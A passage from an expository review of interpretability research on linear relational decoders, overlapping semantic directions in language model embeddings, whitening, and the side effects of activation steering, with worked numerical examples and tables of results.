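Here s is the residual stream vector at the last token of the subject's name, usually from an early or middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. Such a map is called a linear relational embedding.

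Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and b from how o responds to small changes in s, rather than training them. If s were a single number and o were s², the same method would approximate o by the tangent line 6s − 9 near s = 3 and by 10s − 25 near s = 5. The average of the two lines is 8s − 17, which gives 15 at s = 4, close to the correct value of 16. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, s and o have 4,096 numbers each, so the slope is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, called the Jacobian. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians and the constants for eight subjects per relation.

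The averaged slopes in W were too small. In the four relations checked, the difference in the model's output between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. For GPT-J, W was therefore multiplied by 2.25.

A decoder's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the decoder and the full model rank the same token first. The measure includes only facts that the model gets right, and only the first token of each answer. Multiplying W by 2.25 raised the average faithfulness from 43% to 59%.

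A decoder could be faithful even if the model doesn't use the same information, so they also tested whether changing s would change the model's output. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used the inverse of W to calculate which change in s should turn the output for "trumpet" into the output for "guitar", and added that change to his vector. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction is then "guitar".

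| Relation in GPT-J | Different answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to native language | 30 | 65% | 87% |
| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The test left out facts that GPT-J gets wrong, so missing facts don't explain the lowest scores. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves names of people and companies in a nonlinear way.

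But the method may also be too crude to find a linear map that exists. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear readouts on thousands of sentences to match a model's answers to questions about each sentence, such as what tense it is in. For tense in Gemma 2 2B, the trained readout's agreement with the model was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for a decoder made from Jacobians. Ravfogel and colleagues credit their positive results partly to using more examples per relation. Low faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a relation has no linear decoder.

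### Trying each decoder on the other relations

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues applied each relation's decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They used three models (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B) and the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues had compiled. Their version of faithfulness compares the decoder's answer with the correct answer, not with the model's own.

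Most of the 47 decoders worked best on their own relation and badly on the others, but a few pairs scored above 0.7. To investigate these overlaps, Christ and colleagues built a larger set of 79 relations, many of which they expected to share a property.

In this set, the scores formed blocks. The decoders for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic each scored about 0.65 on all three relations. The occupation decoder scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic decoder did. Another block contained relations whose answers are countries, such as the country where a landmark is or where a language is the main one. A third contained antonyms of adjectives, nouns and other kinds of word. Decoders scored zero on relations that had no property in common with their own. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B formed the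 same kind of blocks.

Christ and colleagues conclude that these decoders extract a property of the subject, such as its country, and don't represent one particular relation. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the vector for "Kyoto" is c + k, where c is a "Japan" direction and k contains everything else about the city. The vector for "sushi" is c + f, where f contains everything else about the food. Let u be the output vector for the answer "Japan", and let the decoder for cities contain the term ucᵀ. If c has length 1 and is perpendicular to k and f, then

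ucᵀ(c + k) = u and ucᵀ(c + f) = u.

The decoder gives "Japan" for both, although its training examples were all cities.

Christ and colleagues grouped six relations under "age", including the names of young animals and the birth years of presidents, but these relations did not form a block, because none of their decoders worked for the others. The gender relations formed two blocks, one for roles such as occupations and one for named people such as actors and athletes. If all these decoders used a single gender direction, we would expect one block, so the model may represent the gender stereotype of nurses separately from the gender of a particular actor.

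### Guessing, spelling and copying

A decoder can succeed on another relation without extracting a shared property. Gender has only two possible answers in this dataset, so a decoder that always gives the more common one is right at least half the time. On the list of 19 occupations, it would get at least 10 right, while a score of 0.65 means about 12 right. The gender block is therefore weak evidence by itself, even though it looks like the clearest case.

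The country block is more convincing because the 27 cities in the original dataset belong to 21 countries, so always naming the same country would be right for at most seven cities, or 26%.

Other overlaps come from spelling. The decoder for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives. Christ and colleagues think this is because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective, and the test checks only the first token. A decoder that copies the beginning of a word would score well without representing comparison.

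They also found an "identity" block in which the decoder can copy part of the subject. Its relations include one that links a theorem to the mathematician it is named after and one that links a computer chip to its manufacturer. They had also assigned "independence movement of a country" to this group because the answer can come from the movement's name, even though the answers are countries.

Relations can also share answers for unrelated reasons. Of the 18 countries that appear in both the capital and largest-city relations, nine have a capital that is also the largest city. A decoder that always named the capital would be right about the largest city for half of these countries.

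### Fitting 47 decoders into one small network

If decoders share structure, it should be possible to store them together in less space. A separate matrix for each of the 47 relations takes 47 × 4,096², or about 788 million, numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single network that builds every matrix from shared parts. In one form, the matrix for relation R is

W_R = P_out (r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + r₈T₈) P_inᵀ.

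P_in picks out, say, 100 directions in the subject's vector. Each of the eight matrices T₁ to T₈ turns 100 numbers into 100 others, and P_out turns the result back into a vector with 4,096 coordinates. The network calculates the eight weights r₁ to r₈ from the model's embedding of the relation. Only these weights differ between relations, so all 47 decoders use the same 100 directions.

With these sizes, P_in and P_out have 819,200 parameters, the eight matrices have 80,000, and the step from the relation's embedding to the eight weights has 32,768, for a total of about 932,000. Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than the full set of decoders made from Jacobians, whose accuracy averaged 0.41. They also did better than separate decoders of limited rank. A million parameters split among separate decoders would allow each relation only about two directions for reading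 and two for writing.

The comparison with the Jacobian decoders isn't quite fair, because those used eight examples per relation, while Christ and colleagues trained their networks directly on the correct answers. Compression by itself also doesn't show that the relations share properties. Christ and colleagues compressed the original 47 relations, which had few overlaps in the earlier test. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks in which one vector of 128 coordinates held the answers for 16 random relations with nothing in common.

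Compression depends on the language model's vectors. When Christ and colleagues replaced the subject and object vectors with fixed random ones, small networks couldn't learn even the facts they were trained on.

The networks were tested on subject–object pairs held back from training. Across the 79 relations, the average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the relation's most common answer, so the decoders do generalise to new subjects on average. The network did better than this guess for 49 relations, equally well for 8 and worse for 22, which is more than a quarter of them.

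### Relations missing from training

Because the network calculates a decoder from a relation's embedding, it can produce decoders for relations it hasn't trained on. Christ and colleagues held back 20 of the 79 relations from training. The network scored higher than majority guessing on 15 of them, but it worked well only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two decoders were practically interchangeable. It could recognise a new relation as another question about countries, for example, but it couldn't construct a decoder for an unfamiliar property.

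The results for arithmetic were very different. Christ and colleagues used 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 17", and held back about a quarter of them. The network averaged 0.96 on the held-back relations. It could no longer answer new questions when the researchers replaced the relation embeddings with random vectors.

A decoder for "plus 6" must do more than extract a property, since 13 + 6 and 13 − 3 have the same subject and different answers. One way to do this would be to represent the number n as n times a direction u. Then adding k means moving the vector by ku:

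nu + ku = (n + k)u.

All the addition decoders could use the same matrix and differ only in the constant ku, so the constant for "plus 7" would be halfway between those for "plus 6" and "plus 8". Christ and colleagues don't establish that the models work this way, but some regular pattern would explain why a network can fill in missing arithmetic relations. Relations such as "capital of" and "mother of" don't lie on a comparable scale.

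### Swapping the matrices of two relations

Testing a whole decoder on another relation can also miss shared structure. A decoder for capitals never outputs a currency, so it will score zero on currencies even if it identifies the country in the same way as a decoder for currencies. Two relations would also look unrelated if their answers had the same arrangement but along different directions.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the constant b from one relation with the matrix W from another. They needed pairs of relations with the same subjects but different answers. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they chose 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city, and 24 athletes with a known sport and playing position. The table gives the number of correct answers.

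| Constant from | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix from the paired relation | Matrix from "currency" | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | – | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | – | 6 |

The decoder still named 12 capitals with the matrix for largest cities and the constant for capitals. This is possible because the model scores each token by a dot product, so the contributions of the matrix and the constant add up. For Australia, for example, the matrix might give 3 points each to "Canberra" and "Sydney" and none to "Paris". If the constant for capitals adds 2 points to "Canberra" and "Paris" and none to "Sydney", the totals are 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Paris". With the constant for largest cities, "Sydney" would score highest instead. Neither constant can pick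 out an Australian city by itself, which fits the zeros in the last column.

In these pairs, the matrix mostly identifies the subject and the constant mostly specifies the kind of answer. This supports the idea that decoders for different relations use the same information about the subject, including relations that would score zero on each other in the test by Christ and colleagues. But the matrices aren't fully interchangeable, since the currency matrix preserved only about half of the correct answers.

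The experiment covers only two pairs of relations. "Father" and "mother" would have been a stronger test, because they share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer, but their decoders hardly ever gave the right name. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the multiplier for W while looking at an earlier version of the experiment that used the same athletes and some of the same countries.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated their edits by inverting each relation's matrix W, so if the matrices for "capital" and "largest city" are nearly the same, editing a country's capital could also change its largest city. They measured success only on the relation they edited. In the one-layer networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts, edits to one relation left most of the others intact, but those relations had no property in common.

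### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

On OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital, 7.5% for a person's father, and 5%, the lowest, for a company's CEO. If the matrix mostly extracts information about the subject, these differences might depend on what the subject's vector already contains. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues built an "entity lens", which doesn't use the relation.

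For a country such as Japan, the lens starts from the neutral prompt "Japan is known for". Like Hernandez and colleagues, Rohweder and colleagues calculated Jacobians, which describe how the model's final vector responds to changes in the subject's vector, but they did so for other countries in the same neutral prompt. They multiplied each Jacobian by the difference between the vector for "Japan" and the vector for that other country, and averaged the results. The average gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary that favours what sets Japan apart from the other countries. They then looked up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation, such as "Tokyo" for the capital. A relation's score depends on the median rank over its subjects.

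The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 5,000 for fathers. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, where 1 would mean that both put the relations in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.78 after the researchers adjusted for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer tokens are. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, such as people.

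The vector for a country therefore seems to contain its capital before the model has read a question about capitals. It may also hold several other attributes, as vectors do in the networks trained on random facts, but some are much more prominent than others. On this account, a relation is easy to decode if its answer is one of the things the model most readily associates with the subject.

Rohweder and colleagues checked this interpretation by letting the model write freely about each subject and counting how often the correct object appeared. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, a person's father 11% and a superhero's main enemy 6%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct object in its top five.

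They also replaced W with a version of the lens that doesn't subtract the vectors of other subjects, and kept the relation's constant. The resulting decoder got 21 of the 24 athletes' sports right, compared with 22 for the original. For countries, it got 7 capitals and 4 largest cities right, compared with 12 of each for the original. So the lens captures only part of what the decoders use.

The frequency of facts in the training text could partly explain why the two measures agree. When a subject and object often appear together, the object could become both easier to decode and more prominent in the model's output about the subject. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, followed models during training and found that edits like those of Hernandez and colleagues worked better for relations whose subjects and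 objects often appear together, with a correlation of 0.82. In OLMo-7B, an older model, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about a thousand times. In OLMo-3-7B, though, the frequency of such pairs correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46, less than the lens did.

The prediction was also weaker in the six other models Rohweder and colleagues tested, with correlations from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, a simpler readout that compares the subject's vector directly with the unembeddings did better than the lens, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.66.

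### Where the prediction fails

The lens underestimates faithfulness when a relation has very few possible answers. For the continent of a landmark, faithfulness was 92%, although the model's answer typically ranked only around 270th in the lens. Merullo and colleagues left this relation out of their analysis because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. A decoder can therefore match the model on most of these landmarks without using any information about the particular landmark.

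By contrast, faithfulness falls below the trend across relations when nearly every subject has a different answer. For fathers, the trend predicts a faithfulness of about 45% from the lens score, but the actual figure is 7.5%. Mothers and CEOs are also well below the trend. In these relations a decoder has to pick one of hundreds of names, and a single affine map may not rank the correct name first even when it is moderately prominent.

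Scoring only the first token causes other errors. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University", so a decoder could match it without identifying the institution. Faithfulness first appeared to be 100% for presidents' birth years and election years because the model and the decoder were both predicting a space before the number. After Rohweder and colleagues put the space in the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

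The lens is also much worse at predicting which individual facts a decoder will get right. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.24. One reason is that the subject's vector may represent something other than the subject. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token in the lens was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associated the surname with a law firm known for work on whistleblowing. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned words about computer-controlled machining, or CNC. A decoder may fail on such subjects even if it works perfectly on vectors that represent the right actor or star.

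### Answers about invented subjects

A decoder that combines information about the subject with a constant for the kind of answer will produce an answer for any subject, even one the model knows nothing about. For athletes, the constant alone gave the right position 7 times out of 24.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that this could be a source of made-up answers. They asked four language models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The correct response was to decline, but a model might say that the nonexistent Tedoso Hall is in the United States. They also measured how well an affine map fitted each relation for real subjects. Models made up answers more often for relations that the maps fitted better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

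When the models got facts about real subjects wrong, the more linear the relation was, the more often the wrong answer was of the right type. A wrong answer about who made a product might be "Nike", a real company, while a wrong answer about someone's father was often a person who doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues didn't intervene on the models' vectors, so they can't say whether the linear structure causes the made-up answers. Relations with few common answers may be easier to fit and easier to guess, and the researchers say their controls don't fully separate these explanations.

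## Twenty-eight word scales that overlap in Gemma 3's embeddings

People tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. If a language model gives correlated properties overlapping directions, its directions for softness and kindness should overlap. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for such overlaps by comparing directions in Gemma 3's token embeddings with people's ratings of the same words.

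### Three factors behind many word scales

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold or beautiful–ugly. They found that three numbers per word could reproduce ratings on dozens of scales with little loss. These numbers correspond roughly to evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Similar factors appeared in many countries and cultures.

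Three numbers are enough only because the scales are correlated. If people rate a word as good, they probably also rate it as kind, healthy and beautiful. A word's kindness rating might be 0.8 times its evaluation, minus 0.3 times its potency, plus a remainder specific to kindness. The three numbers summarize the ratings well when these remainders are small.

Kozlowski and colleagues used Boutyline and Johnston's recent survey of 1,750 people in the United States, which took its 360 words from a 1958 study. Each person rated only some of the words, and each rating in the final data is an average of about 24 people's ratings. The comparison with Gemma 3 left out 59 words that aren't single tokens in the models, along with scales that nearly duplicated others, had unreliable ratings or lacked enough antonyms. 301 words and 28 scales remained.

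### From antonyms to a direction

To find a direction for a scale such as kind–cruel, Kozlowski and colleagues took ten pairs of antonyms with similar meanings. They subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / |pⱼ − nⱼ|.

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the embeddings of the positive and negative words in pair j. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and d.

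Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with "kind" at (3, 2) and "cruel" at (−1, −1). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.8, 0.6). If "gentle" minus "harsh" is (3, 4), the same step gives (0.6, 0.8), and the average of the two results is (0.7, 0.7). A word at (4, −3) then has a score of 0.14, which puts it slightly toward the kind end of the scale.

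Averaging matters because the two words in a pair can differ in unrelated ways. For example, "kind", unlike "cruel", can also mean "type". Averaging over ten pairs tends to reduce these unrelated differences and keep the property that all the pairs express. Subtraction also removes anything that all embeddings have in common.

### Angles that match a survey

The embedding scores for the 301 words correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and found similar but somewhat weaker relationships in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

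The scales in Gemma 3 12B also overlapped in a way that closely matched the survey. Two scales overlap if, for example, words that score high on kindness also score high on beauty. The correlations between scales in the model correlated with those in the survey at 0.82 for the survey words, and at 0.73 when the model's scores covered its whole vocabulary.

But correlated scores don't require overlapping directions. Points at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have perfectly correlated coordinates, although the two axes are perpendicular. So Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the cosines between the 28 directions. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in a space with more than a thousand dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.03 or less.

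These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey of 1,750 people. This is good evidence that much of the overlap reflects meaning. If the model had packed unrelated features together wherever there was room, we would not expect the cosines to match the survey correlations.

### What the three components contain

Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the words' scores on all 28 scales. The first three components explained 40% to 55% of the variance in the embeddings and a larger share in the survey. If the scales were uncorrelated and varied equally, three components would explain 11%.

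| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bad–good and sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Bad–good |
| Second | Passive–active and slow–fast; "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | Blank–colorful and bland–savory; "plain" and "base" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| Third | "Plain", "chair" and "box" against "tornado", "child" and "puppies" | Excited–calm and fast–slow; "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

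In both the survey and Gemma 3, the first component is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity. The second component separates weak things from powerful ones, such as an army, in the survey, but in Gemma 3 it is closer to what Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy, as in a vibrant curry. The model's three components therefore aren't simply Osgood's three factors.

These components also leave out about half of the variance, so a model that kept only them would lose much of the difference between, say, a kind word and a beautiful one.

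The analysis doesn't show why any two scales overlap. The model might have a general "good" direction. If the directions for "kind" and "beautiful" each have length 1 and a component of 0.55 along it, and share nothing else, their cosine is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.3. Or the model might have no separate feature for "good", and the two directions might align only because kind things are often beautiful. Principal component analysis would find a direction of shared variation in either case.

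### Moving "winter" towards "beautiful"

To test whether the overlaps affect the model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues gave the model a version of the survey. Each prompt asked whether it associates a word more with one adjective or its opposite, for example "kind" or "cruel". They also supplied the beginning of the reply, so the model only had to choose the adjective. They compared the probabilities of the two adjectives and averaged the results over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options.

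They then changed the word's embedding and asked again. For "winter", they might add a vector 0.35 times as long as the embedding, along the beautiful–ugly direction, and scale the result back to the original length. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind.

The size of this side effect in the embedding follows from the angle. Let w be the embedding of "winter", b the beautiful direction and k the kind direction, all with length 1. To keep the sums simple, suppose that w starts perpendicular to both directions and that b and k have a cosine of 0.3. The new vector is

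w + 0.35b.

Its length is √(1 + 0.35²), or 1.06. After rescaling, the beauty score rises from 0 to 0.35/1.06 = 0.33. The kindness score also rises, from 0 to 0.35 × 0.3/1.06 = 0.10, although the only vector added was a multiple of b. If the cosine between b and k were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the kindness score would rise by less than 0.02.

This calculation gives the change in the input vector, but the later layers determine how much the answer changes. In all three Gemma models, side effects on the answers increased with the cosine between the two directions. They were largest in the 1-billion-parameter model, at about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales, and smaller but still substantial in the larger models.

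In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the experiment in middle layers, where researchers more often steer models. They built directions for 32 scales from the vectors that Llama and Qwen3 models compute for short prompts about each word. Spillover from one scale to another was again proportional to the cosine between their directions.

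In Llama 3.1 70B, the spillover was much weaker than in the 3B model, but the intended effects were also about ten times weaker. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is mainly harder to steer, so the weaker spillover may not mean that large models keep their features more separate.

Measuring changes in percentage points can also hide side effects. Increasing the odds by half raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 95% to only 96.6%. In Qwen3 1.7B, many side effects looked close to zero because the model already gave its answers probabilities near 100%. They no longer clustered near zero when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in the log-odds.

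### Making separable concepts perpendicular

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) instead choose a way of measuring angles that makes unrelated concepts perpendicular, so that they don't overlap. They can do this because a model's predictions don't fix the angles between its output vectors.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian aren't separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once.

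To find a suitable measure, Park and colleagues assume that a random word's value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They show that the ordinary dot product of two directions u and v can then be replaced with

uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction. This is the same as multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and taking the ordinary dot product. The operation, called whitening, shrinks directions in which words vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Other measures would also satisfy the assumption, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them.

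An invented space with three coordinates shows what whitening does to overlapping scales. Let the first coordinate be general goodness, with a standard deviation of 3 across the vocabulary. The other two each have a standard deviation of 1, and all three are uncorrelated. Whitening then divides the first coordinate by 3:

| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| "Kind" direction | (1, 1.5, 0) | (0.33, 1.5, 0) |
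| "Beautiful" direction | (1, 0, 1.5) | (0.33, 0, 1.5) |
| Cosine between them | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Kindness score of a word at (6, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The two directions overlapped only through general goodness, and whitening nearly removes the overlap.

It also suggests a better steering vector. Park and colleagues steer with Σ⁻¹u instead of u, which in this example changes the vector for "kind" from (1, 1.5, 0) to (0.11, 1.5, 0). Steering with the original vector would raise the beauty reading by 31% as much as the kindness reading, and the new vector would raise it by only 5% as much. The model's output becomes kinder while the general "good" component hardly changes.

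Park and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, languages and male–female. For 26 of them, the differences between matching word pairs pointed in a common direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular after whitening, but related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. When they steered the final vector for "Long live the" towards "female", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In a similar test, steering didn't change how likely "King" was relative to "king".

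The near-perpendicular angles are weaker evidence than the steering results, which show an intended change with little effect on another property. Lee and colleagues point out that random concepts would be nearly perpendicular too, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the pattern appears practically everywhere, including places where it shouldn't.

### What whitening costs

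When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token embeddings, the average correlation between the word scores and people's ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that people use the shared variation when they judge words, so removing it makes the scores match people's ratings less closely. In the invented example, a word that is simply good loses more than half of its kindness score, though people might well call it kind.

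Noise could also explain part of the drop. Whitening enlarges the directions in which embeddings vary least, and an average of ten antonym pairs may be inaccurate there. One could separate the two explanations by whitening only the few directions with the most variation.

Park and colleagues ask which properties could vary independently, and explicitly set aside correlations in ordinary text. They treat beauty and kindness as separable because a thing can be beautiful and cruel, even if most beautiful things are kind. Whitening is more useful for changing one property while keeping others the same, but ordinary cosines are more useful for anticipating side effects and for predicting how people or an unmodified model will judge a word.

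*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) combines both ideas by applying the same whitening to concepts for different languages and treating the remaining overlap as a sign that the languages are still associated in the model.

### Side effects that cosine doesn't predict

Cosine similarity works much less well for behaviours such as refusing requests or giving long explanations. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B along about 50 directions each. A separate model then rated the resulting texts from 1 to 4 for each of 67 behaviours.

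Steering along each direction significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in these side effects, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. Low similarity to the refusal direction was therefore no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

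The side effects also depended on which behaviour Ong and colleagues steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two behaviours is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't correctly predict both effects in these pairs.

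Such asymmetry doesn't even require a nonlinear model. It can arise because the vector that produces a behaviour differs from the readout that detects it:

| | Steering vector | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Each steering vector raises its own readout by 1. Adding the vector for thoroughness raises the readout for uncertainty by 0.5, while adding the vector for uncertainty lowers the readout for thoroughness by 0.5. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so a reader who looked only at their cosine would expect no side effects.

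Ong and colleagues used this distinction to better predict the side effects of steering. They trained a readout for each behaviour in a later layer, and a linear map that estimates how a change in the steered layer will appear in that later layer. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

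These results don't contradict the word-scale results, which came from a much narrower test. Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word and asked the model to choose between the same antonyms that had defined the directions, so their steering vectors and readouts were probably closely related. Ong and colleagues changed every position in the text and rated whole answers.

A single pattern, ranging from brief answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured. The main pattern in unsteered answers explained only about 10% of the variance, so the pattern in the side effects didn't come simply from how often the behaviours occurred together.

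### When the steering vector is inaccurate

A simple way to try to reduce side effects is to make two steering vectors perpendicular by subtracting from the first its component along the second. This leaves the first vector with 95% of its length if the cosine between them was 0.3, but only 44% if it was 0.9.

Forcing overlapping directions to be perpendicular can remove something the model uses. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that the directions for personality traits such as agreeableness and openness are correlated. Making them all perpendicular substantially weakened steering, apparently because the traits rely on shared structure.

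It may also be unnecessary when the side effect is small. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards "nervous" also made the model more careless, but the increase was only 18% of the increase in nervousness. If the 0.60 were a cosine and both readouts lay along the trait vectors, we would expect 60%.

Overlap doesn't seem to determine whether steering works in the first place. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, made steering vectors from 38 datasets for six models. Each vector is the mean difference between the model's vectors for examples with and without a property. They compared its squared length with the spread within each group:

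|μ|² / (total variance with the property + total variance without it).

This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's answers.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and reached a conflicting result, finding no useful relationship between the size of the mean difference and the quality of steering. The denominator may explain this, since a difference of 10 is hard to see if examples vary by 20 within each group, while a difference of 2 is clear if they vary by 0.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

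To find out why the ratio predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial vectors from features with known directions. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, and at −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. A clear separation between the groups therefore shows that the examples have yielded an accurate direction, but gives almost no information about whether other features lie close to it.

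In that experiment, averaging over enough examples could remove the other features because they were present at random, but it doesn't remove correlated properties. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Making the two vectors perpendicular made the results clearer, but hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic, apparently because some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. If every warm example also flatters the user, the mean difference contains both properties, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. Estimating a direction for warmth alone would require warm answers that disagree with the user.

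## Temperatures and metaphors: related domains without a shared direction

Two sets of concepts can be closely related even if their directions barely overlap. A model might encode that boiling water is at 100 °C and icy water just above 0 °C without a "hot" direction shared by the words and the numbers. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests for such relations by checking whether two sets of concepts have the same internal arrangement.

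*Representation is Representation of Similarities* (Edelman, 1996) credits the idea to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who called it second-order isomorphism. A mental image of a square doesn't have to be square, but it should be more like the image of a rectangle than the image of a green flash. The similarities among the images match the similarities among the things, even if no image resembles its object.

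### From concepts to moves

Cowley and colleagues first made a steering vector for each concept. They used two continuations for each of 72 prompts, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. For "snow", another language model wrote two descriptions of the same scene, one with snow and one without water in any form. For a temperature, they used fixed templates, one with a thermometer reading and one stating that no clear reading was available. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average residual stream vectors for the two kinds of text, scaled to length 1. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained no water words.

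The next step is to subtract one concept's vector from another's in the same domain. Cowley and colleagues call the result a move:

m(x→y) = v_y − v_x.

Subtracting the vector for icy water from the vector for boiling water removes whatever the two have in common, such as being about water. The corresponding difference between temperatures is the vector for 100 °C minus the vector for 1 °C.

Within each domain, the researchers calculated the cosine between every pair of moves. This shows, for example, whether "icy to boiling" is more similar to "cold to hot" than to "cool to warm". They then ranked the pairs by similarity in each domain and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation does not depend on any angle between a water vector and a temperature vector.

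Finally, they shuffled which temperature belonged to which word and recalculated the correlation, up to 5,000 times. The real pairing should give a higher correlation than nearly all the shuffled pairings.

### An example with four temperatures

Suppose a model has four dimensions and represents icy, cold, hot and boiling water as (1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0), (3, 2, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0). It represents 1, 8, 55 and 100 °C with the same numbers in the last two coordinates, so 1 °C is (0, 0, 1, 1). There are six moves in each domain:

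| Move | Water | Celsius |
|---|---|---|
| Icy to cold, 1 to 8 °C | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Icy to hot, 1 to 55 °C | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Icy to boiling, 1 to 100 °C | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
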